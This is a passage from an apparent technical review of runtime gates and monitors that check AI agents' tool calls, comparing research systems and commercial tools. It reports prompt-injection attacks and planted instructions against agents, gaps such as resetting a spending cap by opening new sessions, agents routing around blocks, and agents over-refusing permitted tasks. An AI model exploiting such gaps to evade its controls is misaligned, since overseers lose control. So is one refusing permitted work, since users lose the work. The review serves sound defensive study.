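The agent in the top row never received the procedure, so its 32% doesn't measure disobedience. The prompted agent is a more useful comparison. It refused many permitted tasks, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more conditions, it completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. On a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but completion of permitted tasks fell to 68%.

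The contracts did much worse on recorded SOPBench runs than on live ones. They caught 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs across 23 models, and only 55% of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. The paper attributes this to missing rules, because correcting the most influential of the yes-or-no values raised the overall share by just 0.3 percentage points. The live and recorded tests used different samples, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a deterministic gate with a missing rule misses the same violation every time, and the live 98% is weak evidence of how many rules are missing.

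ContrAgent replayed recorded attacks on 22 models from AgentDojo, the office benchmark that Ray used. Its contracts blocked a consequential call if the target came from a tool's output, the user hadn't mentioned it, and it wasn't a legitimate target for the task. The share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. For GPT-4o alone, it fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds.

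These numbers look better than they should for two reasons. The list of legitimate targets came from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a company wouldn't have for a new request. Also, a replay ends at the first block and counts the attack as stopped, although Ray's experiment suggests that some agents go on to do harm by another route. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some only changed what the agent wrote in its answer.

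The same contracts can score finished runs. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, ContrAgent identified the unsafe ones with an F1 score of 91.8%. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the correct result in all four attempts on 60% of retail tasks, but every task had at least one attempt with a violation. Nearly every successful run broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks on which all four attempts were both correct and free of violations rises from 0% to 59%.

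### MENTOR: advice, and no early finish

*MENTOR* (October 2026) concerns agents that must complete a task while following a written manual. In its main example, a travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. It allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason.

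Temporal formulas specify the order of the calls, and other constraints restrict their arguments. The gate tracks each route separately, so checking the distance to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

Before any run, a program turns the formulas into a finite game. The agent picks a call, the environment picks the result, and each position records what the manual still requires. The program marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a requirement or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps fulfil an outstanding requirement. During a run, the gate looks up these marks and uses Z3 to handle the arguments.

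Suppose the agent tries to book a train straight away. The gate refuses, returns the sentence from the manual, and suggests the exact distance check to make. The distance turns out to be 700 km, so a flight is allowed. When the agent then asks for business class, the gate refuses again and suggests the same booking in economy. Only a confirmed booking fulfils the duty to book, so until then the gate also refuses "done", the call that ends the task.

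On the main benchmark, MANTRA, an agent could make 40 calls, but the gate stopped refusing "done" after 25. An agent that keeps trying can therefore end the task without fulfilling its duties.

MANTRA has 191 tasks in the four domains tested, and each agent attempted every task five times. The figures are the average percentage of attempts that succeeded, without and with the gate:

| Model | Operations (47 tasks) | Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | Retail (57) | Airline (44) |
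|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 → 61 | 48 → 59 | 12 → 39 | 24 → 60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62 → 80 | 48 → 78 | 31 → 53 | 46 → 75 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63 → 84 | 41 → 73 | 35 → 49 | 46 → 59 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 72 → 79 | 67 → 77 | 46 → 49 | 63 → 67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72 → 82 | 71 → 77 | 39 → 53 | 47 → 65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 → 78 | 71 → 80 | 29 → 41 | 67 → 67 |

Small models gained the most. The smaller differences are somewhat doubtful because the paper's baselines vary between tables. Without gating, Qwen3 succeeded in all five attempts on 45% of the Operations tasks in one table and 28% in another.

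The MENTOR paper also tests AgentSpec on MANTRA, using rules from the paper's own translation procedure. AgentSpec did better than MENTOR's written advice in only 2 of 16 combinations of open-weight model and domain, both with Qwen3.6 27B. A stronger model may be better at finding the permitted route without help. On the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and 5 runs ended with no flight booked.

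*MENTOR* also reports results on two domains of SOPBench, which the paper calls AgentOrca. The share of tasks on which Qwen3 succeeded in all five attempts rose from 37% to 80% in the bank domain (51 tasks) and from 23% to 92% in healthcare (39 tasks). ContrAgent's percentages on this benchmark measure something different, so they can't be compared with these.

A third benchmark, SOP-Bench, does not check the arguments of tool calls. In 68% of the patient-intake runs that the benchmark scored as successful, ungated Qwen3 had registered a patient with details that didn't match what it had looked up.

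A gate's suggestions don't help if the agent ignores them. In one task, Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient with low magnesium and tried to hand over milk before checking the inventory. The gate suggested the check, but the agent kept proposing the milk and never treated the patient. With open-weight models, the gate can instead set the probability of writing the forbidden call to zero and raise the probability of a useful one. With this control, Llama checked the inventory, found cheese, and treated the patient. The gate still has to check the finished call because it restricts each argument separately, and two values that are acceptable on their own may form a forbidden combination.

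The gate added little time per call, but agents made more calls. Qwen3.6 proposed 10.1 calls per retail task, up from 5.9, at around 50 seconds each, so a task took about 50% longer. Reading the free text with GPT-4.1 cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task.

### From a policy to formulas

*MENTOR*'s translation procedure uses three language-model agents: a translator, an evaluator and an orchestrator. The translator turns the manual into formulas and argument constraints. The evaluator writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program then applies the formulas to the examples and lists the disagreements. The translator either corrects a formula or contests the label by citing the manual, and the orchestrator settles any remaining disagreements. The process repeats until the formulas and labels agree or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

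Agreement between the translator and the evaluator is some evidence that the formulas are right, but both start from the same text, so they can agree because they misread a sentence in the same way. Requirements that none of the examples cover also go untested.

The paper doesn't count wrong formulas. It measures their effect by having different models run the procedure. For the Operations domain, the percentages of tasks on which three attempts out of three succeeded were:

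| Formulas written by | Llama 3.1 agent | Qwen3 agent | Gemma 4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 68 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8 | 11 | 34 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9 | 34 | 68 |

Changing only the translator could halve an agent's success rate, since the manual, the tasks and the agents were the same in every row. No translator was best everywhere. In retail, the Llama agent's success rate was 9% with GPT-5.5's formulas and 28% with Claude Opus 5's.

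The other systems offer more evidence on translation. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a tenth of the risky cases and tested them on the rest. For the robot, 96% of the tasks the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. For code, they caught 87% of the risky cases. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy. Qwen3-8B scored the same with Claude's rules as with the hand-written ones, although Claude had added some unnecessary checks. ContrAgent's procedure translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review, and people inspected the rules before the experiments.

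Even carefully written formulas can leave gaps. The τ-bench policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts the original method or any payment name that contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks for this itself, the formula would allow a refund to somebody else's gift card, and a compliance score based on it would still be 100%.

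### When a language model supplies the labels

A correct formula can still give the wrong result if the values it refers to are wrong. MENTOR uses a language model, the labeler, to set these values based on the user's request and any free-text results. For example, the labeler reads a sentence about the distance to Chicago and picks "under 500 km" or "500 km or more".

A single labeling error can determine which actions the gate allows for the rest of the run. The formula forbids every later flight on a route once the labeler has marked a result as "under 500 km". If the labeler wrongly applies that label to the Chicago route, the gate will block all later flights there. If it fails to apply the label to a route that is under 500 km, the gate will allow a forbidden flight. And if it labels "I really need to be there" as an urgent reason, the agent may be able to book business class.

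*MENTOR* tested this by changing only the labeler. The figures are again percentages of tasks on which all three attempts succeeded:

| Labeler | Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3 agent | Sneaky Sasquatch, Gemma 4 agent | Retail, Qwen3 agent | Retail, Gemma 4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 79 | 35 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 62 | 39 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68 | 60 | 44 | 28 |
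| Gemma 4 | 7 | 7 | 42 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2 | 9 | 40 | 25 |

In Sneaky Sasquatch, a poor labeler made the gate much worse than no gate. Without a gate, the Qwen3 agent succeeded in all five attempts on 33% of these tasks and the Gemma agent on 23%. In retail, the labeler hardly mattered. The harm from a poor labeler evidently depends on the domain, so a developer has to test the labeler on each new manual.

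The labeler also reintroduces a risk that a deterministic gate is meant to remove, because it reads tool results, which can contain an attacker's text. It can only return one of a few labels, so planted text can't add a rule or approve a call directly, but it might cause the labeler to choose the label that makes a call permissible. Structured results, such as a distance returned as a number, avoid this problem where the tool's developer can provide them.

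### Which gates look ahead

Suppose a company has two rules. After a refund, the agent must send the customer a receipt. After archiving a case, it may no longer write to the customer. The agent has made a refund and now proposes to archive the case. Archiving breaks neither rule yet, but it leaves no way to obey both. The four gates would treat the proposal differently:

| Gate | Question it asks about a proposed call | Archiving before the receipt |
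|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Does a written rule apply to this action now? | allows it, unless someone wrote a rule for this case |
| ContrAgent | Does it permanently break any single contract? | allows it |
| Agent-C | Could the run still satisfy all the rules together? | refuses it |
| MENTOR | Does it make a violation unavoidable? | refuses it, if both rules are part of the same game |

ContrAgent does search its contracts for conflicts before deployment. These two pass, because an agent can obey both by sending the receipt first.

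Agent-C's lookahead requires only one good continuation. A solver using this test would approve the start of the one-phase rollout, because the run can go well if no incident occurs before it finishes. Gu and Zhu's supervisor blocks the start, because the run can also go badly in a way that the gate couldn't stop.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, are stricter about the agent's own plans, requiring it to submit each new subgoal with the possible ways of completing it. A gate checks all of them against the task the user approved. In 48 test cases where the plan had drifted from the task, the gate let no forbidden state occur, and the agent completed all 48 matching harmless cases. The gate doesn't anticipate outside events, but if the relevant facts change, it suspends the work until the plan is authorised again.

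MENTOR comes closest to a supervisor, because its game includes results that the gate cannot choose. It is less clear how cautious this makes it, because the paper also describes a safe call as one after which a compliant run still exists, and a single lucky series of results would satisfy that. It could hardly require success against every possible result, since an airline might reject every booking. The environment in this game moves only in reply to a call, so the game cannot represent an incident that occurs between two calls unless the designer treats the incident as part of a call's result.

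Gu and Zhu claim that earlier stateful gates for agents apply written rules or a learned model, and that none uses a supervisor computed to stay safe under every uncontrollable outcome. They name ProbGuard, which monitors a learned probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour, and AgentSpec. The claim is correct for AgentSpec and also fits Agent-C and ContrAgent. MENTOR is a partial exception, since it computes its refusals in advance from a game with uncontrollable results. But it has no proof that these refusals are the fewest possible, and unlike Gu and Zhu's method, it doesn't weigh them against the retries they cause.

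## Sequence rules on commercial agent platforms

In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) added a gate for sequences of calls to Bedrock AgentCore, its commercial platform for running agents. AWS also released Dogwood, an open-source language for writing the rules. Like most of the research systems, this gate checks each call against the rules and the history of the run and has no model of the plant. The platform's earlier gate, which AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March, did not use the run's history, and AWS had good reasons for that design.

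### Why Cedar judges one request at a time

The earlier gate uses Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. A Cedar rule permits or forbids a request based on the user, the tool and the arguments. The gate allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains the design. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so decisions are fast and the same request always gets the same answer. A program can also turn a set of rules into a mathematical formula and prove facts about every possible request. AWS gives examples of mistakes that this analysis finds:

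- A rule allows refunds to customers whose tier is both gold and platinum, so it allows none. The author meant "or".
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, but another forbids all their refunds under $500, so the first has no effect.
- A change to a discount rule adds a condition and looks stricter, but it lets through an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version blocked.

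The tradeoff is that Cedar cannot block an email based on what the agent read earlier. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer, invents a different account number, and transfers money to it. Each call is checked separately, and both pass.

### From request to decision

Every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. Dogwood adds conditions about earlier events, using past-time operators like "once" and "since" with a time limit, as well as counts and sums. When a bank's agent proposes a transfer, the check goes as follows:

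1. The call arrives at the gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. It carries a session identifier, and the gateway knows which user the agent is working for.
2. The policy engine uses the identifier and the user's identity to find the session's history.
3. The engine works out whether each condition about the past is true and adds the answer to the data about the request. Cedar then decides as usual, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains.
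4. If the rules allow the transfer, the gateway passes it to the tool.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event in the history. A "request" is a call the gate authorised, a "response" is a call the tool completed successfully, and an "error" is a call the gate refused or the tool failed to complete.

Because responses include the tool's output, a rule can require the destination of a transfer to match an account that a lookup returned earlier in the session. This solves the problem of the invented account number. A company can also use errors to block transfers for three minutes after the gate refuses a lookup. This resembles the earlier defence against refusals that reveal information, but an ordinary tool failure would also trigger the block.

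The history covers only calls that go through the gateway, so a script's unreported file reads are missing from it. The rules do not cover tools in another AWS account or region. If a request passes through a server the company runs itself, that server has to forward a token that links the request to its session.

### An approval that works once

AWS gives a rule for single-use approvals, under which the gate permits a transfer if an approval has completed within the last hour and no transfer has completed since that approval. Apart from the time limit, this rule is much like the earlier formula with "since".

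Only a completed transfer uses up an approval, which leaves two gaps. One gap appears when the agent requests two transfers right after one approval. The first transfer is still running and has no response when the gate checks the second, so the gate allows both.

The other gap is the lost acknowledgement that Xu and colleagues studied. If $500 leaves the account but the tool reports a timeout, the history contains an error and no response, so the approval still counts as unused and the agent can send another $500. The same behaviour is convenient when a transfer really has failed, because the agent can retry without asking the user again, but the gate cannot distinguish the two cases.

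Replacing "completed" with "requested" also fails, because Dogwood includes the current request in the history it checks. Each transfer would use up its own approval, and the gate would refuse them all. The earlier formula avoided this with "previously", an operator that AWS does not list for the platform. A rule that refuses a transfer when requests outnumber approvals would fix both problems. AWS's examples compare counts only with fixed numbers, so a developer would need to check that the platform can compare two counts.

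AWS's single-use rule also lets any approval cover any transfer. AWS's *Temporal policies* avoids this in its example of a share sale, which needs an approval for the same stock and number of shares. But that approval stays valid for an hour, during which the agent can repeat the sale. A company would want to combine the two rules, and the syntax appears to allow it.

### A spending cap and three transfers at once

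AWS's example spending cap adds up the amounts of all transfers requested in the last five minutes, including the current one, and forbids the current transfer if the total reaches 3,000. With transfers of 1,000 each, the first two go through and the gate refuses the third.

It matters that this rule adds up requests. InfoQ retells AWS's example of an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 cap. None has finished when the gate checks the others:

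| Transfer | Total of completed transfers | Decision | Total of requests, including this one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| second | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| third | $0 | allow | $6,000 | refuse |

The two rules differ by one word, but the rule based on responses lets $6,000 through. Adding the current amount to the completed total would not help, because the gate would calculate $2,000 each time.

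AgentCore handles only one authorisation request at a time in each session, so two checks cannot read the history at the same moment. This error can still occur, because the gate can check all three transfers in turn before the bank has completed the first.

The drawback of adding up requests is that a transfer the bank rejects still counts towards the cap. Two failed $2,000 transfers would leave less than $1,000 for the rest of the period, although no money had moved. For a spending limit, overcounting is better than undercounting. A total of requests also includes any transfer whose acknowledgement was lost, which a total of responses would leave out.

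### What a new session forgets

AWS documented these limits as of August 2026:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Temporal policies per policy engine | 25 |
| Temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| Longest time window | 24 hours |
| History that a rule can use | one session |

The last and most serious limitation is that the caller supplies the session identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. Under a $5,000 cap, an agent could transfer $4,000 in each of ten sessions, moving $40,000 without breaking the rule in any of them. AWS warns that such limits do not stop a determined caller and recommends them only for callers that cooperate.

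How much this matters depends on who sets the identifier. The model cannot change it if trusted software attaches it to each call, but an agent that can write its own requests to the gateway can start a new session at any time.

AWS's published accounts differ on what happens when the identifier is missing. According to its August post, the gateway generates a new one, which would let a caller reset a count by leaving the identifier out. According to the documentation, the request fails with an error, which is much safer. A company should test which behaviour it gets.

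Sessions can also end for innocent reasons. Adding or updating a temporal policy ends every active session on that engine, so tightening a spending cap at noon also erases the record of the morning's spending. AWS recommends keeping sessions short because each handles only one authorisation request at a time, but short sessions weaken a cap.

When a reset clears the history, rules that forbid an action after an earlier event stop working, while rules that require an earlier event become stricter. For example, if the agent may not email outsiders after reading a confidential file, the gate allows the email because the history no longer contains the read. If a transfer needs an approval, the gate refuses it even if it was approved before the reset.

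For a firmer cap, the payment service can track each customer's daily total and issue a reservation for each amount that fits under the cap. The gate then enforces the rule "no transfer without a reservation for this amount". A new session starts without reservations, so the agent gains nothing by opening one. The service must also ensure that each reservation is used for only one transfer, because the gate has the gaps described above.

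### What the lost analysis was worth

Cedar's automated analysis does not work on conditions about the past. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS built a separate language, Dogwood, instead of extending Cedar. Dogwood's core is part of metric first-order temporal logic, which combines time limits with variables for data such as account numbers. No program can settle every question about rules in the full logic. Checking one request against a recorded history is far easier, although it can take longer as the history grows.

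The rules that AWS printed in its August post show how useful an analysis would be. They are for a private bank's trading agent, and each has a description and a table of expected decisions. Several do not match their descriptions:

- The rule that should cap trades at $60,000 per session adds up a cost field from price lookups instead of trades.
- The rule that should suspend trading after 15 minutes without contact with the adviser is the wrong way round. It permits trades only if there has been no contact in the last 15 minutes.
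- Five of the seven rules are separate permits that cover the trading tool, and a single permit is enough. The rule about approvals permits any trade under $25,000, so with all the rules loaded, a $15,000 trade would go through even after the session had reached a correctly written cap.

A single test would expose the reversed rule. The problem with the permits is harder to find because each rule may pass its own tests, and the error appears only when the rules run together. Cedar's analysis checks whole sets of rules for such interactions.

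A company can keep part of the benefit by writing every rule about history as a "forbid". A forbid overrides every permit, so adding forbids can only reduce what the gate allows. If the ordinary permissions are in plain Cedar, any action that the analysis proves they never allow remains impossible. The approval rule then becomes "forbid a transfer unless there is an unused approval". Writing the cap as a forbid also fixes the problem with the five permits, since no permit can override it.

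The company would still have no proof that the forbid rules leave the agent a way to finish its task. Two of them could block each other, like the earlier gates for tests and approvals. That risk is reasonable for caps and approvals, because plain Cedar cannot express those rules. Dogwood's additions bring no benefit for a rule about a single request.

### Checking sequences before deployment

AWS has since begun to offer proofs about sequences too. On 1 December 2026, it announced Greenlight, a service available in preview (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and logs of earlier tool calls, automated reasoning looks for conflicts, and people approve the result. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that teams can see which recorded calls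 a proposed change would have blocked.

In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says that before rules take effect, Greenlight uses a solver to search the possible orders of an agent's tool calls for one that breaks a rule. The rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. He says the service also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading confidential files and emailing outsiders.

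Greenlight's search may work better than Xavier and colleagues' search did for agents that choose freely among their tools. Dickson's description suggests that Greenlight's search accounts for the gate's rules. If so, each forbidden path it finds reveals a gap in those rules that someone can close before the agent runs.

AWS overstates what the proof covers when it claims, as Wheatley reports, that a company needs to test each rule only once because the proof covers every situation. As Dickson points out, the proof assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so it does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value misses other spellings, and the solver cannot settle some questions. The permissions check also covers only the gateway that the company names, so it does not rule out the agent reaching another one.

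Dogwood is also available outside the gateway. When AWS released the language, it provided an interpreter for trying out rules but advised against using it in production. By late November, AWS had introduced a Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, an open-source agent sandbox that uses Dogwood. A sandbox is a good place for such rules because an agent with a command line can do a lot without calling a tool through the gateway.

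Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains that NVIDIA's agent sandbox is adopting Cedar partly because a program can always determine how two sets of Cedar rules compare. NVIDIA plans to add temporal policies later.

AWS's own plans for Dogwood include rules about what must eventually happen, which the gate cannot enforce by refusing calls alone.

### American Express and Invariant

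American Express approaches the problem from a fixed business process. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026), published in July, gives the example of a transfer with four steps: verify the customer's identity, validate the account, approve the transaction, and execute the transfer. What the company calls Tool Sequence Guardrails check three things before each call:

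- The agent has completed the steps that this one requires.
- The call belongs at the current point in the process.
- The agent has not used up the permitted number of attempts.

This is close to an automaton with a counter. It suits a process whose steps are already written down, while Dogwood's rules can restrict a few calls and let the agent arrange the rest. A refusal identifies the missing step, so the agent can complete it and try again. This is sensible because agents in Zheng and colleagues' experiment complied much more often when they received a reason.

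The article describes a design pattern, not a product that others can inspect. It does not explain how the check handles simultaneous calls or steps whose outcome is unknown. The limit on attempts would at least bound the damage from repeated transfers.

Invariant Labs, a Swiss start-up, released Guardrails in April 2025, more than a year before Dogwood. Guardrails runs between the agent and its model or tools. A developer describes a pattern of events, such as a call that reads an inbox followed by a call that emails an unknown address, and the software blocks the run when the pattern appears. It allows everything the rules don't forbid, which is the opposite of AgentCore's default. This makes it quicker to add to an existing agent, but a harmful sequence that nobody has described will pass.

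Neither AWS's documentation of temporal policies nor American Express's article reports how many harmful runs the checks stopped or how many legitimate tasks they disrupted. AWS's tables show the decisions its example rules should produce, not measured results. The early users of Greenlight that Pogorelec names, including Delta Air Lines, describe how they plan to use it.

A company can collect some of this evidence itself. AgentCore's gate can record its decisions without enforcing them, so a company could run it for a few weeks of normal work and count how many useful calls a new rule would have refused. Like other logs of ungated runs, the record would contain no reactions to refusals, and few attacks unless the company stages some.

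## Monitors that judge a whole run

The gates described so far enforce written limits. To catch harms that no one has written a limit for, such as the stalker's file compiled from ordinary searches, developers use monitors that learn from past runs, or language models that read the run and judge it. Such a monitor can serve as a gate if it reaches its verdict before the next action and can hold that action back.

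### Learning what is normal

The idea is older than language models. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, looked for intrusions in the order of a program's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel. They first recorded which calls followed which, within a short window, while the program ran normally. Their example of a normal run is

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

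With a window of four calls, the record lists which calls may come one, two or three places after each call. For example, "read" may come one place after "open", and "mmap" may come two or three places after it. If a new run has "open" instead of "mmap" in fourth place, 4 of its 18 pairs of calls are missing from the record, a mismatch rate of 22%.

The main test used sendmail, a mail program. The researchers sent 112 varied messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, the record needed only about 1,500 entries. They then ran known attacks on sendmail and on a printing program. With a window of eleven, three of the four attacks had mismatch rates between 1.7% and 5.3%, and the fourth had 0.3%. A harmless fault, in which two mailboxes forwarded messages to each other, reached 2.3%, so no threshold would have caught every attack without flagging the fault. Normal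 mail produced almost no mismatches, but the record came from the same kinds of messages, so this is weak evidence about false alarms on real mail.

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also recorded programs in live use for *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998). In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest used detection to gate calls, delaying or aborting unusual ones.

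The method works because a program's code is fixed, so its calls keep appearing in the same short patterns. An agent puts together a new sequence for each task, so an unusual sequence may only mean an unusual request. Forrest and colleagues suggested trying a Markov chain, which records how often each step follows another, not just whether it does.

### Predicting a violation from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) applies a Markov chain to agents. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on.

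1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, here "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed", and marks the unsafe combination.
2. The developers run the agent many times, and software translates each step into one of these combinations, or states.
3. The software counts the moves between states and converts the counts into probabilities. In the example, the robot turns the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from the kitchen, or about 17%. The software also adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move nobody has observed yet doesn't get a probability of zero.
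4. During a run, the monitor calculates the chance of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold.

Some invented numbers show the calculation in step 4. Suppose the stove is on. From the kitchen, the robot switches it off and finishes with probability 0.8, or leaves with probability 0.2. Once away, it returns with probability 0.7 or stays away too long with probability 0.3. Let *p* be the chance of an eventual violation from the kitchen and *q* the chance once the robot has left. Then

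*p* = 0.2*q* and *q* = 0.3 + 0.7*p*

which gives *p* ≈ 0.07 and *q* ≈ 0.35. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor lets the robot cook, because its chance of staying safe is 0.93. It intervenes when the robot leaves, because the chance falls to 0.65, although the robot has not broken the rule yet.

Someone still has to define what counts as unsafe, though not the sequences that lead to a fire. The chain also assumes that the next move depends only on the current state. If the robot tends to leave the stove on after its third errand, the monitor will miss this pattern unless one of the conditions counts errands.

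In the household experiments, the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the monitor learned from 30 runs of each task:

| Response when the chance of staying safe is too low | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
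| warn the agent and let it choose again | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent worked better on both measures than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5. The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work.

Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor warned of every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario. In three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and each check took about a tenth of a second. The longest average warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%.

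The method has a statistical guarantee, but these experiments don't meet its requirements. To estimate the household probabilities to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the monitor would need between 530 and 100,000 runs instead of 30. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of conditions.

### Following changes inside the model

As a language model reads, it computes a list of numbers (4,096 for Qwen3-8B) that represents the text so far. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents DART, a monitor that measures how this list changes during a run.

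The developers first collect harmful and harmless runs and calculate the average change that a new message or tool result causes in each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*. If *h*ᵢ is the list before message *i* and *h*ᵢ₊₁ the list after it, the message's score is

*r*ᵢ = (*h*ᵢ₊₁ − *h*ᵢ) · *u*

which measures how far the message moved the list in the harmful direction. DART adds up the scores. With a threshold of 8, four messages that score 2, 3, 2 and 3 trigger an alarm at the fourth, although none of them would do so alone.

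Ordinary messages also move the list, and these movements can hide an attack when DART adds them up. In one test with Qwen3-32B, an ordinary message scored about −28 on average, so the total fell throughout the run and was highest at the first message in all 40 harmful runs. DART therefore removes from *u* the average direction of ordinary changes and the main directions in which they vary. These directions mostly reflect how far the run has progressed and whether a message came from the user or a tool. The correction raised detection of planted instructions from 33% to 78% on Qwen3-8B.

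When the total passes the threshold, DART finds the message with the highest score, adds a reminder that quotes it as unsafe, and has the model choose its next action again. The tests covered six models, each with 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs per benchmark:

| | Harmful task split over several turns (MT-AgentRisk) | Instructions planted in an ordinary run (ASEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs detected | 100% | 60–85% |
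| Harmless runs flagged | 12% on average, 0–28% by model | 0% |
| Harmful runs not refused, without → with DART | 84% → 25% | 97% → 52% |
| Harmless runs not refused, without → with DART | 93% → 85% | 97% → 97% |

The last two rows show how often the agent refused in its final answer, not how often it caused harm or finished the work. Each check added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds.

The perfect detection of split tasks is weaker evidence for adding up scores than it seems. Many of the alarms came at the first message, when there was nothing to add up yet, so something in the opening request already distinguished those runs. In harmful runs with planted instructions, 13% to 16% of the alarms came before the attack began, so they were really false alarms.

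DART also responds to something other than harm. When the researchers planted a harmless instruction in the same format as an attack, an earlier form of the monitor flagged it 98% of the time. It did much worse when the agent misused a tool without any planted instruction, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

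Detecting an attack doesn't help if the response fails. In one set of data-stealing attacks against Qwen3-8B, responding with the reminder raised the success rate from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small model treating the text quoted in the reminder as a new instruction. Withholding the suspicious tool result instead reduced the success rate to zero.

The DART paper compares DART with AgentSpec, the gate with hand-written rules. In this test, DART stopped a run when it raised an alarm, and its threshold was the highest score among the harmless runs used to set it.

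| | Split tasks: attacks that succeeded | Planted instructions: attacks that succeeded | Planted instructions: harmless runs not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 80–100% | 0% | 10–80% |
| DART, halting | 0% | 0–50% | 60–80% |

(Ranges over six models. The planted instructions were in AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks.)

AgentSpec never intervened on the split tasks. Its rules in this test checked whether each action had an authorised target, and every step passed. AgentSpec's conditions can read earlier steps, so a developer could have written a rule about the sequence, but nobody had. There was a suitable rule for planted instructions, and AgentSpec stopped every one of those attacks, although on two models it also blocked most of the harmless work.

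### Language models as judges

A more direct approach is to have a second language model read the run and judge whether it is harmful. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on agents that carried out tasks like disabling a firewall or stealing passwords. The judge assessed every step, and a single "malicious" verdict flagged the task.

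The judges usually detected 65% to 85% of the harmful computer tasks. They generally did worse without the agent's written reasoning. For example, a command that copies image files looks harmless unless the reasoning shows that the agent is preparing to take them without permission. Summarising each interaction and then judging the summaries together improved detection by up to 13%. These rates count only harmful tasks, so a judge that flagged every task would score 100%.

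A judge that rereads the whole history at every step also needs more compute as the run gets longer. Over ten steps of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps' worth of text. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, which keeps short notes instead. Before each action, a small model updates the notes with anything relevant to security, then judges the action from the notes alone. The notes do the same job as a gate's state, but a language model writes them, so they can leave out something that matters later.

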